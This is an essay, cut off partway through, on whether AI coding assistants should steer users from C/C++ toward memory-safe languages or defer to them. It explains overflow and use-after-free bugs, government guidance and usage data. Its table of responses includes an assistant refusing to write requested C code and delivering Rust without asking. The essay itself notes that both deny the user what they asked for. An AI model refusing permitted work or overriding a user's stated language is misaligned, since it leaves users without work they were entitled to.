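# Should coding assistants steer users toward memory-safe languages or defer to their choices?

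## What memory safety is, and where an assistant affects the choice of language

A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only memory it is allowed to use, and only while it is allowed to use it. C and C++ leave this to the programmer, and a mistake can let an attacker take control of the computer. Rust, Go, Java, C#, Swift, Python and JavaScript are called memory-safe languages because they prevent most such mistakes by default. Much of what people use every day still relies on C and C++ code, including operating systems, browsers, routers and cars.

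Until recently, human programmers chose the programming language. Now a coding assistant, an AI model that writes or edits code on request, often influences the choice. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) examined 12,794 active projects started after August 2025 on the code-hosting site GitHub. By a conservative count, 72% showed traces of coding agents, assistants that work through a whole project largely by themselves. If the user has not chosen a language, the assistant chooses one. If the user asks for C, the assistant can write C, argue for another language, or mention the risk and then write C. People disagree about which it should do, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of what goes wrong inside a C program.

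### How a memory error becomes a break-in

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells, each holding one byte. A program sets aside stretches of the row, called buffers, for the data it is working on. In C, nothing stops a program from writing past the end of a buffer into the next cell, which usually holds something else the program needs.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a parser, written in C, for messages that arrive over a network. A parser is the code that takes a raw run of bytes and sorts it into meaningful parts. Each message here opens with two bytes that give the length of the body, and the body follows. The user expects bodies of 256 bytes at most. A careless version looks like this:

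```c
uint8_t body[256];                               /* room for 256 bytes */
uint16_t length = (packet[0] << 8) | packet[1];  /* the sender's figure */
memcpy(body, packet + 2, length);                /* copy that many bytes */
```

The fault is in the third line. `memcpy` copies `length` bytes, but the sender sets `length`, and the code never checks it against the buffer's size of 256 bytes. Ordinary senders set it to values like 40 or 200, so the parser works and passes its tests. If a hostile sender sets it to 5,000 and supplies 5,000 bytes, the first 256 fill the buffer and the other 4,744 overwrite the memory beyond it.

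This is an out-of-bounds write, the entry that MITRE's *CWE-787* defines in a public catalogue of software weaknesses as writing past the end, or before the beginning, of the intended buffer. One of the catalogue's examples is a near twin of the parser: a 64-byte buffer for a host name, which an attacker can overrun by supplying an address that resolves to a very long name. The route from there to control of the machine is short:

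1. When one function in a program calls another, the processor notes the place where work should resume afterwards. This note, the return address, typically sits in the same region of memory as the called function's own variables, `body` among them.
2. The attacker gets a copy of the program, studies it, and works out how many bytes separate the end of `body` from the return address.
3. The attacker composes the 5,000 bytes so that the ones landing on the return address spell out a different address.
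4. The parsing function finishes. The processor reads the altered address and jumps to it.
5. Whatever sits at that address now runs with all the parser's privileges. In the simplest case it is a set of instructions that arrived inside the message. If the parser ran with administrator rights, the attacker has them too.

Compilers, operating systems and processors can obstruct several of these steps without a change of language, which is part of what engineers call hardening. The compiler can place a marker value, called a canary, in front of the return address and have the program check it before the function returns. The operating system can randomize addresses so that an attacker cannot predict them, and the processor can block execution of anything in an area meant for data. MITRE lists all three and calls none of them a complete solution. Canaries catch only some kinds of overflow, and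 the program usually shuts down when they do. Attackers often get around address randomization by using a second bug that discloses addresses. An overflow that only changes a neighbouring variable, such as the one recording whether the sender has logged in, can work without running any code supplied by the attacker.

The same three lines contain a second bug. A sender can claim a length of 200 and send only 10 bytes. The copy then fits in the buffer, but 190 of its bytes come from memory beyond the message, and they leak if the program later echoes the body back. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 worked this way. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, trusted a length field without checking it, so anyone on the internet could copy a server's memory, including passwords, up to 64 kilobytes at a time. A careful C version of the parser therefore needs to check the claimed length against both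 the size of the buffer and the number of bytes received.

The other classic error is use after free, in which a program uses a block of memory it has already freed. A C program requests a block when it needs one and frees it when finished. For example, the parser might keep a record for each connected device that includes the address of the function to run next. When a device disconnects, the program frees its record, but a timer elsewhere in the code still holds the record's location. The memory allocator then reuses the block for the body of a new message, which an attacker wrote. When the timer goes off, the program reads the attacker's bytes as the function's address and jumps to it. *Ownership and Lifetimes*, part of Rust's official documentation, treats data "going away too soon" as a pervasive problem in C and C++.

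Both errors are easy to miss because C's rules don define what happens when they occur. The program may crash at once or run for years. According to DARPA, the US defence research agency, memory errors are the most common type of disclosed software vulnerability (*Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and for All*, 2024). DARPA attributes them to this "undefined behavior" and to the freedom C gives programmers to manipulate memory directly.

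### What memory-safe languages do with the same mistake

Here is the parser again in Rust, with the check still missing:

```rust
let mut body = [0u8; 256];
let length = u16::from_be_bytes([packet[0], packet[1]]) as usize;
body[..length].copy_from_slice(&packet[2..2 + length]);
```

When the message with a length of 5,000 arrives, code added by the compiler compares the requested range with the size of the buffer before copying anything. The range does not fit, so the program stops with an error message that gives both numbers, 5000 and 256, and the return address is untouched. The message that claims 200 bytes but carries only 10 stops the program in the same way. A hostile sender can repeat either message to keep the service down, but an outage is a much smaller loss than a takeover, and the error message points to the faulty line.

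Python, Java and Go also have bounds checks like this one, which catch out-of-bounds reads and writes. Memory-safe languages use one of two methods to prevent access to memory that the program has already freed.

Most memory-safe languages manage memory automatically, usually through garbage collection. While the program runs, a component of the language finds and frees only those blocks of memory that the program can no longer reach. The timer in the example still holds the record's location, so the collector keeps the record. Because the programmer never frees memory by hand, they cannot free it too early. According to the US National Security Agency's *Software Memory Safety* (2023), garbage collection and checking the bounds of every array access both reduce performance.

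Rust manages memory without a garbage collector. Each value has one owner, and the program releases the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code may borrow the value through a reference, but the compiler rejects the program if any reference could outlast the value it points to. *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter of Rust's official handbook, states that none of this slows the program while it runs. It does make more work for the programmer, who would have to restructure the version with the forgotten timer before it would compile. The ownership rules would not have caught the length of 5,000, because that number isn't known until the message arrives, so Rust also needs a check at run time.

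Code that works directly with hardware or the operating system has to access memory in ways no compiler can verify, and Rust provides the keyword `unsafe` for this. According to the official Rust handbook, a programmer can do five things inside an `unsafe` block that ordinary Rust forbids, including following a raw pointer (a memory address with no guarantee attached). The programmer is responsible for making sure those operations are safe. If the programmer is wrong, the old memory errors return, though a reviewer knows to look for them in the `unsafe` blocks. The network parser needs no unsafe code, but a driver for the network card would.

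The definition of a memory-safe language includes "most" and "by default" because the protection has limits. MITRE notes that programmers can turn off the overflow protection in C# and Ada, and that a safe language's interface to native code may still be open to overflows. A Python program that passes its messages to a C library is exposed to the library's faults.

### How much of assistants' work this concerns

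CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, notes that most modern languages other than C and C++ are memory safe. People mainly ask assistants for code in those memory-safe languages. For *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 11,579 sessions with the assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot from 1,300 public code repositories. TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, was the main language in 25.8%, followed by Python (22.0%), JavaScript (13.1%) and HTML (9.4%). C++ and Rust were each below 2.1%.

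Older and larger collections show the same pattern. Anthropic (2025) analysed 500,000 coding interactions with its Claude models from one week in April 2025. JavaScript and TypeScript accounted for 31% of queries, the web-page languages HTML and CSS for 28%, Python for 14% and the database language SQL for 6%. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) counted languages in the code that ChatGPT models produced over 587,568 conversations up to July 2025. The data format JSON and Python led with 20% each, followed by the command language Bash with 16% and JavaScript with 7%. HTML had 3%, and C++ ranked below it. C++ has a somewhat larger share in *BigCodeArena* (2025), which collects people's preferences between models' programs, with 642 conversations against more than 4,000 for Python.

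These samples probably understate C. Two-thirds of the repositories that Tang and colleagues studied had a single contributor, and Anthropic excluded all use through its business plans and programming interface. Firms that make pacemakers or brake controllers also don't publish their chat logs. Projects that have adopted agents do use them for low-level code. *Agentic Much?* (2026), an earlier study by Robbes's team, found that the share of agent-assisted changes to C, C++ and Rust files was close to the median for all languages, which surprised the researchers.

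Among projects with agent-assisted changes, Robbes and colleagues found Rust in 10.5% of those started after August 2025 and in 5.3% of older ones. C and C++ were less common in the newer projects than in the older ones, at 2.2% versus 3.0% for C and 1.3% versus 2.9% for C++. The counts don't show whether users or agents chose Rust.

The choice between a memory-safe language and an unsafe one comes up mainly for operating systems, drivers, embedded code (the software inside devices), and programs that need to be very fast, such as games, databases and video players. It rarely comes up for a web page, a data analysis or a phone app. C and C++ were the usual choice for fast, low-level software for decades because, according to CISA, until a few years ago no language both matched their speed and had memory safety built in. Rust was designed to do both, so an assistant asked for C now has a serious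 alternative to mention.

### Four situations

A user who wants the network parser can come to the assistant in four different positions.

A user starting a new project may ask the assistant to "write a parser for these messages" without naming a language. The assistant can't stay neutral, because it has to choose a language, and it falls back on a default.

A user starting a new project may ask for C or C++ by name. The choice can be a requirement, such as when a chip's maker supplies only a C compiler or a university course teaches C. It can also come from habit or an old online tutorial. The requests are often worded identically, so the assistant often cannot tell which reason applies.

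The parser may have to join an existing codebase, say 300,000 lines of C. Rust and C code can call each other, so the parser could be written in Rust, but the project would then need a second compiler, people who can read both languages, and unsafe code where the two languages meet. In June 2025, the NSA and CISA issued joint guidance in favour of memory-safe languages (MSLs) that allowed for legacy systems and existing codebases, as ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* reported. The agencies wrote of "recognizing where non-MSLs remain practical necessities".

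A team rule may also fix the language. The rule may come from the operator, meaning the company or person that deploys the assistant and sets its standing instructions, or from a project file that coding agents read before they start. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular GitHub repositories for the two most common files of this kind and found at least one in 26.3%. The share was highest for TypeScript projects (40.8%) and lowest for C projects (13.0%). Of the repositories with instructions, 74.4% had rules on code conventions and quality, a category much wider than the choice of language. About three-quarters of all directives came without a reason, so an agent that reads "all code in C" will seldom learn whether the team weighed memory safety and decided against it or never discussed it. In most C projects, the agent will find no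 written rule and will have only the existing code to go on.

### From silent compliance to an unrequested switch

An assistant asked for the parser in C can respond in several ways. It steers when it does anything that makes the use of a memory-safe language more likely than the request alone would. It defers when it works in the language the user has stated or is already using, without pressing for another.

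| Response, from weakest to strongest | In the parser case | Steering? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent compliance | Writes the C parser and does not mention risk | No |
| Safer code in the same language | Checks the length against the buffer and the bytes received; turns on the compiler's hardening options | No |
| One remark | Writes the parser in C and notes once that Rust would stop on an overrun | Yes, mildly |
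| A question before starting | Asks whether C is a requirement or whether Rust would do | Yes, mildly |
| Repeated warnings | Brings up Rust again at every later change | Yes |
| Refusal | Declines to write a network parser in C | Yes |
| Switching language without asking | Delivers a Rust parser to a user who asked for C | Yes |

Safer C offers real protection. Two one-line comparisons completely close both holes in the example. But somebody has to remember such checks for every buffer in the program and again after every change, whereas a memory-safe language applies its checks automatically.

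The single remark, an unsolicited warning of risk, both steers and defers. It steers because some users who read it will change their minds, but the assistant defers in the work itself by still delivering the C parser. A remark confined to the code ("this length needs a check") does not steer. Refusal and the unrequested switch both deny the user the C parser, and the switch ranks higher because the user may not notice it at first.

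A developer could realistically fail to notice the choice of language. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project. Questions to the user made up only 0.4% of nearly two million logged actions. The developers had opted in to public logging, so the figures may not carry over to firms that write firmware. Still, if an agent raises the choice of language only at the end of a long session, the C code already exists and switching means starting again. Some agents submit a plan before they write code, and users in this dataset interrupted at that step disproportionately often, given how rare it was. A question about language would be least disruptive then, because nothing has been built yet.

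Most of this scale doesn't apply when the user hasn't named a language, because there is no stated wish to comply with or refuse. A policy of preferring Rust or Go for such requests is steering under the definition, but it doesn't overrule anyone. When a team rule sets the language, the programmer may fully agree with the assistant's remark but have no power to change the rule.

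## The case for steering toward memory-safe languages

Security agencies in several countries have spent years asking software makers to avoid C and C++ in new code. Advocates of steering argue that coding assistants should follow this advice when they pick a language and mention it when a user asks for C. Rust's supporters add that a strict compiler catches many of an AI model's mistakes. Some also argue that attackers with AI find flaws so quickly that preventing flaws matters more than patching them.

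### What governments recommend

The main US guidance is *Memory Safe Languages*, an information sheet that the NSA and CISA published in June 2025. The agencies want companies to use memory-safe languages in new projects where possible and to introduce them gradually into existing software. ITPro reported that they also advise using these languages for new components in high-risk areas, such as network-facing services. They expect that rewriting a whole codebase will often be impractical, so they would limit rewrites to critical parts that are likely to be attacked. CPO Magazine's *New CISA/NSA Joint Report Reiterates Call for Memory-Safe Languages* gives cryptographic code and file parsers as examples. The network parser described earlier is a clear candidate for a memory-safe language because it would be new code that reads untrusted input.

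The agencies reason that coding standards and analysis tools have reduced memory errors in C and C++ over several decades but cannot eliminate them. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* calls memory-safe languages "the most comprehensive mitigation" for this class of flaw. Google switched to Rust and Java for new Android code while keeping the old code, and memory errors fell to a minority of Android's vulnerabilities.

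The agencies concede a good deal. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA and CISA Urge Adoption of Memory Safe Languages for Safety*, they acknowledge four obstacles:

- Older components are often so entangled that a team can't replace one without changing others.
- Passing data between two languages can slow a program down.
- Many memory-safe languages still lack complete tools and community support.
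- The outside libraries a project depends on may not exist in the new language.

Many organizations would also have to spend heavily upfront on tools, training and restructuring, as CPO Magazine noted, and the savings come slowly and are hard to measure. Where a switch isn't feasible, the agencies suggest hardening through the compiler or memory tagging, in which the hardware labels blocks of memory and checks the label on each access. Compliance is voluntary, and the NSA (2025) asked organizations to consider whether these languages are practical for their circumstances.

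The advice goes back to 2022, when the NSA first recommended memory-safe languages "when possible". The NSA argued then that testing could not make C safe. Even the best static analysers, tools that examine source code without running it, found only some of the memory errors in very simple programs. (The NSA was writing before AI models became good at finding bugs.)

In December 2023, CISA and partner agencies from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand asked manufacturers to publish plans for moving to memory-safe code in *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*, which addressed executives as well as engineers. The agencies did not think better training was enough. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's copy, they wrote that even the most experienced developers introduce serious bugs, and that training should be "a bridge" to stronger controls such as memory-safe languages.

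The White House Office of the National Cyber Director followed in 2024 with *Back to the Building Blocks*, arguing that developers could prevent entire classes of vulnerability by changing programming language, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers are pushing for a shift to memory safe programming languages*. Gregory, in *Can memory-safe programming languages kill 70% of security bugs?*, links the report to a wider aim of shifting responsibility for security and rewarding long-term investment in it. CISA and the FBI then gave manufacturers until January 1, 2026 to have a roadmap for existing products in unsafe languages and show reasonable effort in following it, or else use a memory-safe language, as TechRepublic's *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026* reported.

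In August 2026, CISA again urged software producers to eliminate whole classes of flaw instead of asking customers to patch ever faster, this time in a review of vulnerabilities from the previous two fiscal years. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types of flaw that have ranked among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Memory errors are one of several such groups. Zorz adds that CISA has been urging this change for years and that too many vendors have moved too slowly.

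In all these documents, the agencies were advising manufacturers on what to build, not assistants on what to say to a programmer who asks for C. Newer guidance on AI-written code is also meant for the people in charge of the work. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (October 2026) advises anyone in an organization who uses or oversees AI-generated code. The centre warned that assistants tend to agree with their users, which can lead to weak code. It advised users to ask neutral questions to counter this, and none of the guide's headings concerns the choice of language.

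OpenSSF (2025), an industry foundation for open-source security, published sample instructions that developers can paste into the files coding agents read. Under these instructions, an assistant writing C or C++ should use bounds-checking functions and turn on compiler defences such as canaries. In Rust, it should avoid `unsafe` blocks unless absolutely necessary and justify each one. The instructions apply to whichever of these languages the developer has chosen, so an assistant that followed them would write safer C without steering the user toward another language.

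### From manufacturers to assistants

This guidance supports a rule for assistants only if four premises hold. One is that a program's language is easiest to change before anyone has written the program. If a parser hasn't been written yet, choosing Rust over C takes one word in a prompt. The NSA warned that programmers who switch a mature C project to another language have to learn that language, work more slowly for a time and get through their beginner's mistakes. Google has hundreds of millions of lines of C++ and has called rewriting all of it "impractical", according to *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages* (Fozi, 2025). CISA made the same point about security flaws in general in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, arguing that removing a weakness before release costs less than patching it or responding to an emergency.

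AI is making late changes easier, which weakens this premise somewhat. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) describes how Google's security team replaced C code in giflib, a library that processes GIF images. An AI system translated the code into Rust, and the team checked the result with differential fuzzing, which feeds both versions the same generated inputs and looks for differences in behaviour. The Rust version ran as fast as the original, but the project showed that AI translations still need human oversight. An image library suits this method well because it has a narrow job and a working original to compare against. If such translation becomes routine for larger and messier programs, starting in C will be an easier mistake to correct. Until a program is translated, though, its users are exposed to the flaws in the C version.

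Supporters of steering also argue that an assistant is there early, when choosing a different language takes little work. Government guidance reaches companies with security staff, but it is much less likely to reach one person who starts a project at home and later finds that thousands of people depend on it. The survey of new GitHub projects showed that an assistant is often present, and it can bring up the language while it is still planning the work.

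When the user hasn't named a language, the assistant needs a default. Szoke (2026), in *Why Rust is the Ideal Language for Vibe-Coding*, asked ChatGPT which language to use for agentic coding, and it put Python first. Python is memory-safe, so steering would change nothing in cases like this one. It would make a difference in areas such as drivers, firmware and fast network code, where an assistant that copies common practice might well produce C. Supporters of steering see no reason for the assistant to default to a language that leaves the programmer to prevent memory errors.

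This argument from defaults doesn't cover the user who asks for C by name. To justify steering that user, its supporters must show either that many people who name C have no firm reason for it, or that the interests of the people who will run the software also count. They must also explain why an assistant should question a user's choice of language but not, say, their variable names. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted in CPO Magazine, says regulators now treat memory-safe languages as a structural control that removes whole classes of vulnerability before the software ships, and no longer as a question of "coding style".

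Finally, a safe default must not inconvenience the user much. A user who receives Rust and wanted C can say so in the next message. Where a program can tolerate garbage collection, the assistant can choose Go, Java or Python, which many more people can read. Stuart Madnick, a professor of information technology at MIT, told Fozi that speed has become less of a concern for many applications as computers have become faster and cheaper. He made exceptions for some defence technology and for programs that use a lot of computing power, such as some AI models, where even a modest gain in efficiency saves a lot of money.

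To eliminate memory errors, Google (2025) called for an industry standard that would define levels of memory safety by outcomes, such as freedom from out-of-bounds access, and leave the choice of technology open. An assistant that followed such a standard would prefer Rust for the parser in most settings but could accept C++ on hardware that blocks the same errors.

### The compiler as a check on the model

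The argument so far mostly concerns other people's safety. Rust's supporters think a strict language also helps the person using the assistant. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, Niko Matsakis (2026), one of Rust's lead designers, argues that Rust fits coding agents unusually well because its type system, the set of rules the compiler enforces, keeps them on track. Matsakis openly acknowledges having a stake in this conclusion.

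An agent that writes the forgotten timer from the use-after-free example in C will usually get a program that compiles, passes its tests and fails months later. The Rust compiler rejects the same mistake and shows where the record is freed and where it is still needed. The agent can then restructure the code and compile again, repeating this many times without a human. Szoke, who maintains the Rust toolkit of the software company Sentry, calls code that runs at the first attempt "a weak target" for agents. It matters more that the agent gets precise feedback for its next revision.

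Matsakis doesn't think tests alone can do this job. An agent's program often handles the first few tests well, then fails badly on the next in a way Matsakis could not have imagined. A test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, whereas the compiler applies its ownership rules to every path through the program.

When Matsakis looks more closely, he often finds that the agent misunderstood the logic it was supposed to express, which a compiler is unlikely to catch. He concedes that type systems can show "the absence of bugs, but not the presence of correctness". For example, an agent's Rust parser might read the two length bytes in the wrong order. The program would compile and stay memory-safe, but it would read a length of 40 as 10,240 and stop on an ordinary message. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had made a stronger claim in January 2026, calling Rust "a perfect language for agents"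 on the grounds that code that compiles is approximately correct. Matsakis thinks this is only partly true.

The compiler also cannot guarantee the safety of unsafe code, including the unsafe code inside Rust's own libraries. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, describes how Microsoft researchers used an AI system to search the `core` and `std` libraries, on which most Rust programs rely. They found memory-safety bugs, including some that a program with no `unsafe` block of its own could trigger. The bugs came from misplaced trust in unsafe code. This gap in the guarantee is real but narrow. A repair to a standard library protects every program rebuilt with the new version, whereas a missing length check in a C parser needs its own repair.

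Matsakis offers Rust's recent growth as a sign that developers like the combination. He quotes David Tolnay, a well-known Rust developer, as saying that Meta's engineers had written twice as much of their own Rust code so far in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. This shows that a large company can take up Rust very quickly once agents do much of the writing, but it is weaker evidence that the compiler is the reason. Tolnay put TypeScript's growth even higher, at 1,200% over the previous year, and Matsakis himself mentions that agents make it easy to try new languages and that people expect Rust to be fast. A count of lines also can't show whether the code has fewer flaws.

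The compiler argument supports a smaller set of languages than the government guidance does. The NSA and CISA accept Python as memory-safe, but an agent that writes Python gets much less checking before the program runs. An assistant concerned only with memory errors could use Python for most requests that don't specify a language, while one that followed Matsakis would choose Rust more often, including for programs that nobody would have considered writing in C.

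### Prevention when AI finds flaws faster

In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded that AI increases the speed and scale of cyberattacks. Its *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) also describes agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. According to Verizon's 2026 data breach report, which Zorz cites, exploiting a vulnerability has become the most common way attackers get into a network. Memory errors are prominent among these vulnerabilities, ranking second, third and ninth in MITRE's 2025 list of the ten weaknesses behind known attacks.

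Defenders have the same tools. CISA has been running Anthropic's Mythos model on the source code of federal software, according to *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (Tarre, 2026). But a backlog builds up because human teams still have to verify and fix each flaw the model flags, and every customer then has to install the fix. Microsoft's patches for August 2026 covered 418 vulnerabilities, 62 of them critical, according to *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026* (Marinho, 2026), although that count doesn't show how many of them AI found. In April 2026, the US standards agency NIST narrowed its work on the national vulnerability database, giving priority to flaws that attackers were already exploiting and to software the federal government uses. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* concludes that reports of flaws are arriving faster than anyone can check,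 rank and repair them.

The US government is responding to the backlog partly through Gold Eagle, a programme that uses AI to help coordinate the handling of flaws. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts think the government oversold the programme, though it could help organizations decide what to patch first. Supporters of steering argue instead for preventing memory errors, because nobody has to find, report or patch an error that never enters the code, or install the fix. CISA made a similar point before the backlog grew, saying that code in a memory-safe language stays memory-safe with no further work, while other defences need constant upkeep.

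Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, both former CISA officials, make the wider case. They led the agency's Secure by Design campaign and helped persuade hundreds of companies to pledge to build safer products. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* that they have now started their own group. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek argue that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities. They also propose structural changes to how the United States records flaws, so prevention is only part of their programme.

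Some of the evidence for urgency concerns problems that memory-safe languages don't fix. GAO's two recent examples involved a laboratory for testing malware and an attack with stolen passwords, and a different programming language wouldn't have stopped either. The top flaw on MITRE's list is an injection flaw, in which a program treats an attacker's data as a command, and a carelessly written Rust program can have that flaw too. Steering users toward memory-safe languages also doesn't fix existing C code, which most of today's patches repair.

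Faster discovery could even be an argument for using C. If an AI reviewer can find both missing length checks in the parser before release, a C parser with a good reviewer might be safe enough. Supporters of steering would answer that someone must run the review again after every change and act on the results, whereas Rust's checks are automatic.

### What a safe default costs the user

The weakest premise is that a safe default is only a small burden on the user. A user who doesn't specify a language and receives a Rust parser may be unable to read it. Their colleagues may have the same problem, and the library they planned to use may exist only in C. The NSA and CISA concede that companies face most of these problems, but companies can at least pay for training. The user can ask for another language in one message, but only if they realize early enough that Rust will be a problem.

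LeMagIT's *Oui, l’IA agentique accélère le passage à Rust, mais attention aux déconvenues* (2026) reports that AI has made it much easier to rewrite code in Rust, but that deep expertise in software architecture remains essential. In *RIIIR*, the summary of a June talk, Matsakis concedes that agents "fail to make best use of Rust's idioms". Such code can be memory-safe but still awkward for an experienced Rust programmer to maintain.

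The usual reply is that the coding agent now does the hard part. Engineers at the web-hosting company GoDaddy write that Rust still has a learning curve, but that autonomous systems absorb a substantial portion of it because compiler errors now go to the agent. This is one company's account of its own work, and it addresses writing code more than understanding it. The user remains responsible for a program they may be unable to check. Supporters of steering can answer that many users are in the same position with C. Someone who wouldn't notice the missing length check in the three-line parser isn't checking the C version either, and the mistake does more damage in C.

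## The case for deferring to the user's choice

The simplest reason to defer is that the user usually knows much more about the project than the assistant does. An assistant that defers can still write careful C and answer truthfully if the user asks about Rust.

### What the assistant cannot see

Suppose the network parser will run on a microcontroller inside an industrial pump. The pump can injure someone if it starts at the wrong moment, so an outside assessor must approve its software before the manufacturer can sell it. The team uses a certified C compiler, meaning an assessor has already accepted evidence that it translates programs reliably. An engineer opens two source files and asks the assistant for a parser in C.

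Almost everything that decided the language lies outside those two files:

- The certificate covers particular versions of one C compiler. To use Rust, the team would need a certified Rust compiler for this chip, or would have to gather the evidence itself.
- The chip may have no Rust compiler at all. GCC, a long-established family of compilers, supports more processor designs than Rust's usual compiler does. Antoyo (2026), in *rustc_codegen_gcc*, describes a project to connect Rust to GCC that was still waiting for reviews of many of its changes in September 2026.
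- The manufacturer's network library and drivers are in C, so a Rust parser would need unsafe code wherever it exchanged data with them.
- The chip has little room to spare. Google (2025), introducing its Wasefire firmware project, named limited processing power, memory and storage as a key difficulty of such work, which it said often requires deep expertise.
- A failed bounds check in Rust normally stops the program, so the pump's engineers would have to decide what the motor does next.

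Coding rules for this kind of firmware also often forbid programs from requesting memory while they run. A program that never requests or frees memory can't have the use-after-free error from the forgotten timer. In this pump, then, Rust's main advantage would be its bounds checks, and the assistant can add the two missing comparisons in C.

The engineer typed "in C" without explanation because the team considers the choice settled. The assistant is unlikely to find the reasons in the project's files, since few C projects have written instructions for agents and those instructions rarely include reasons. If the assistant suggests Rust, it tells the engineer something they already know, and it may repeat the suggestion in later sessions and to other engineers.

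The best reply is that a certified compiler doesn't make the program correct. If a parser lacks a length check, the compiled program will still accept the 5,000-byte message. Constraints also change. At least one certified Rust compiler, Ferrocene, is now sold for a limited range of processors, and an engineer who last checked five years ago may not know about it. A hobbyist with no such constraints may also make the same request. Local knowledge is therefore a very good reason not to deliver Rust to someone who asked for C, but a weaker reason not to ask about the choice, since the engineer can explain the certificate in one sentence.

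### Code the user can read

Programmers can check code only in a language they can read. In *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?*, Mark Seemann (2026) considers it reasonable for people who intend to oversee AI-written code to pick a language they know. Herb Sutter, a leading figure in C++, goes further in *Schneier on LLM vulnerabilities, agentic AI, and "trusting trust"* (October 2025), writing that no code except tests should go in under his name until he or a trusted expert has reviewed it in detail and fully understood it.

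A reviewer who knows C but not Rust could miss a bug in the Rust version of the parser. The C version builds the length from two bytes with `(packet[0] << 8) | packet[1]`, and an experienced C programmer sees at once which byte comes first. The Rust version calls `from_be_bytes`. Writing `from_le_bytes` instead would swap the bytes and still compile. A Rust programmer would probably spot the wrong letter, but a C programmer reading Rust for the first time might not know that it matters.

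Most security flaws in some C programs have nothing to do with memory. One such program is curl, a widely used tool and library for transferring data over the internet. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl's development, judged in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026) that a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented 14 of them, or 17.3%. By that estimate, programmers would have had to catch the other 67 in Rust too.

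By a rough calculation from these figures, if curl had been written in Rust and its reviewers had let through 21% more non-memory flaws because they read Rust less well, the total would still have been 81. This count treats all flaws as equally serious, though, and the result depends heavily on the program. *The Great Refactor* (Bradley and Sastry) cites estimates that memory errors cause around 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ codebases. At that share, reviewers would have to let through more than three times as many non-memory flaws to cancel the benefit.

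Nobody seems to have measured how much worse developers are at reviewing AI-written code in an unfamiliar language, so the loss could be anywhere from trivial to serious. A reviewer who knows the language may also be hard to find. In a December 2025 essay, Sutter used survey data to argue that C++, Python and Java had each gained about as many developers in one year as there were Rust developers in total.

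Seemann's own essay contains a strong reply. Seemann asks whether readers would trust an important system on the internet if an AI model had written it in C, and answers, "I wouldn't." Tests might persuade people that the system works, but it is much harder to convince them that code nobody has read is secure. Seemann would prefer a language whose compiler rules out as many errors as possible, even if people find it inconvenient to write. One of Seemann's examples is Idris, which has a very strict type system and which few people read.

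The advice to choose a familiar language therefore depends on whether the user will read the code. The pump's engineers will, because an assessor may question them about it. Someone who accepts whatever the agent produces gets no benefit from being able to read C. Even a careful reader may not need C, since many C programmers can read Go or Python well enough to review a small parser for an ordinary server.

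### The cost of changing language

If the parser has to join 300,000 lines of C, writing it in Rust gives the team extra work long after the assistant has finished. For example, whoever investigates a crash must be able to follow it from Rust into C. C++ projects face a further difficulty because, as Sutter explains in *C++ safety, in context* (2024), Rust achieves its guarantees partly by representing data in a way that is incompatible with C++. The two languages can exchange the simple kinds of data that C supports, but anything richer is hard to pass between them.

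A team can avoid mixing languages by rewriting everything, but until recently this was usually unrealistic. A full rewrite in Rust used to be "a terrible idea" because it took so long, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. AI models didn't help much at first. *Translating C to Rust* (Larson, 2025) reports results from CRUST-Bench, in which models translate 100 C repositories and have to satisfy hand-written Rust tests. OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on 15% at the first attempt and 37% when it could repair its mistakes. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) raised the success rate of another older model, GPT-4o, from 54% to 80% on 2,653 C programs by letting it make repeated repairs. It also reports that some kinds of vulnerability in the C code survived in the Rust translation.

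Agents have since rewritten whole products. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, moved it to Rust from Zig, a low-level language that leaves memory management to the programmer. Many of Bun's bugs had been use-after-free errors and similar mistakes that the Rust compiler rejects. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work and disclosed that Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

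### How Google replaced giflib

Google's replacement of giflib shows in more detail which work AI now does in such a project and which work people still do. The library dates from 1989 and runs in web browsers, game consoles and smartphones, according to GIFLIB, the project that maintains it. 何 (2026) described the replacement in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* for the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media.

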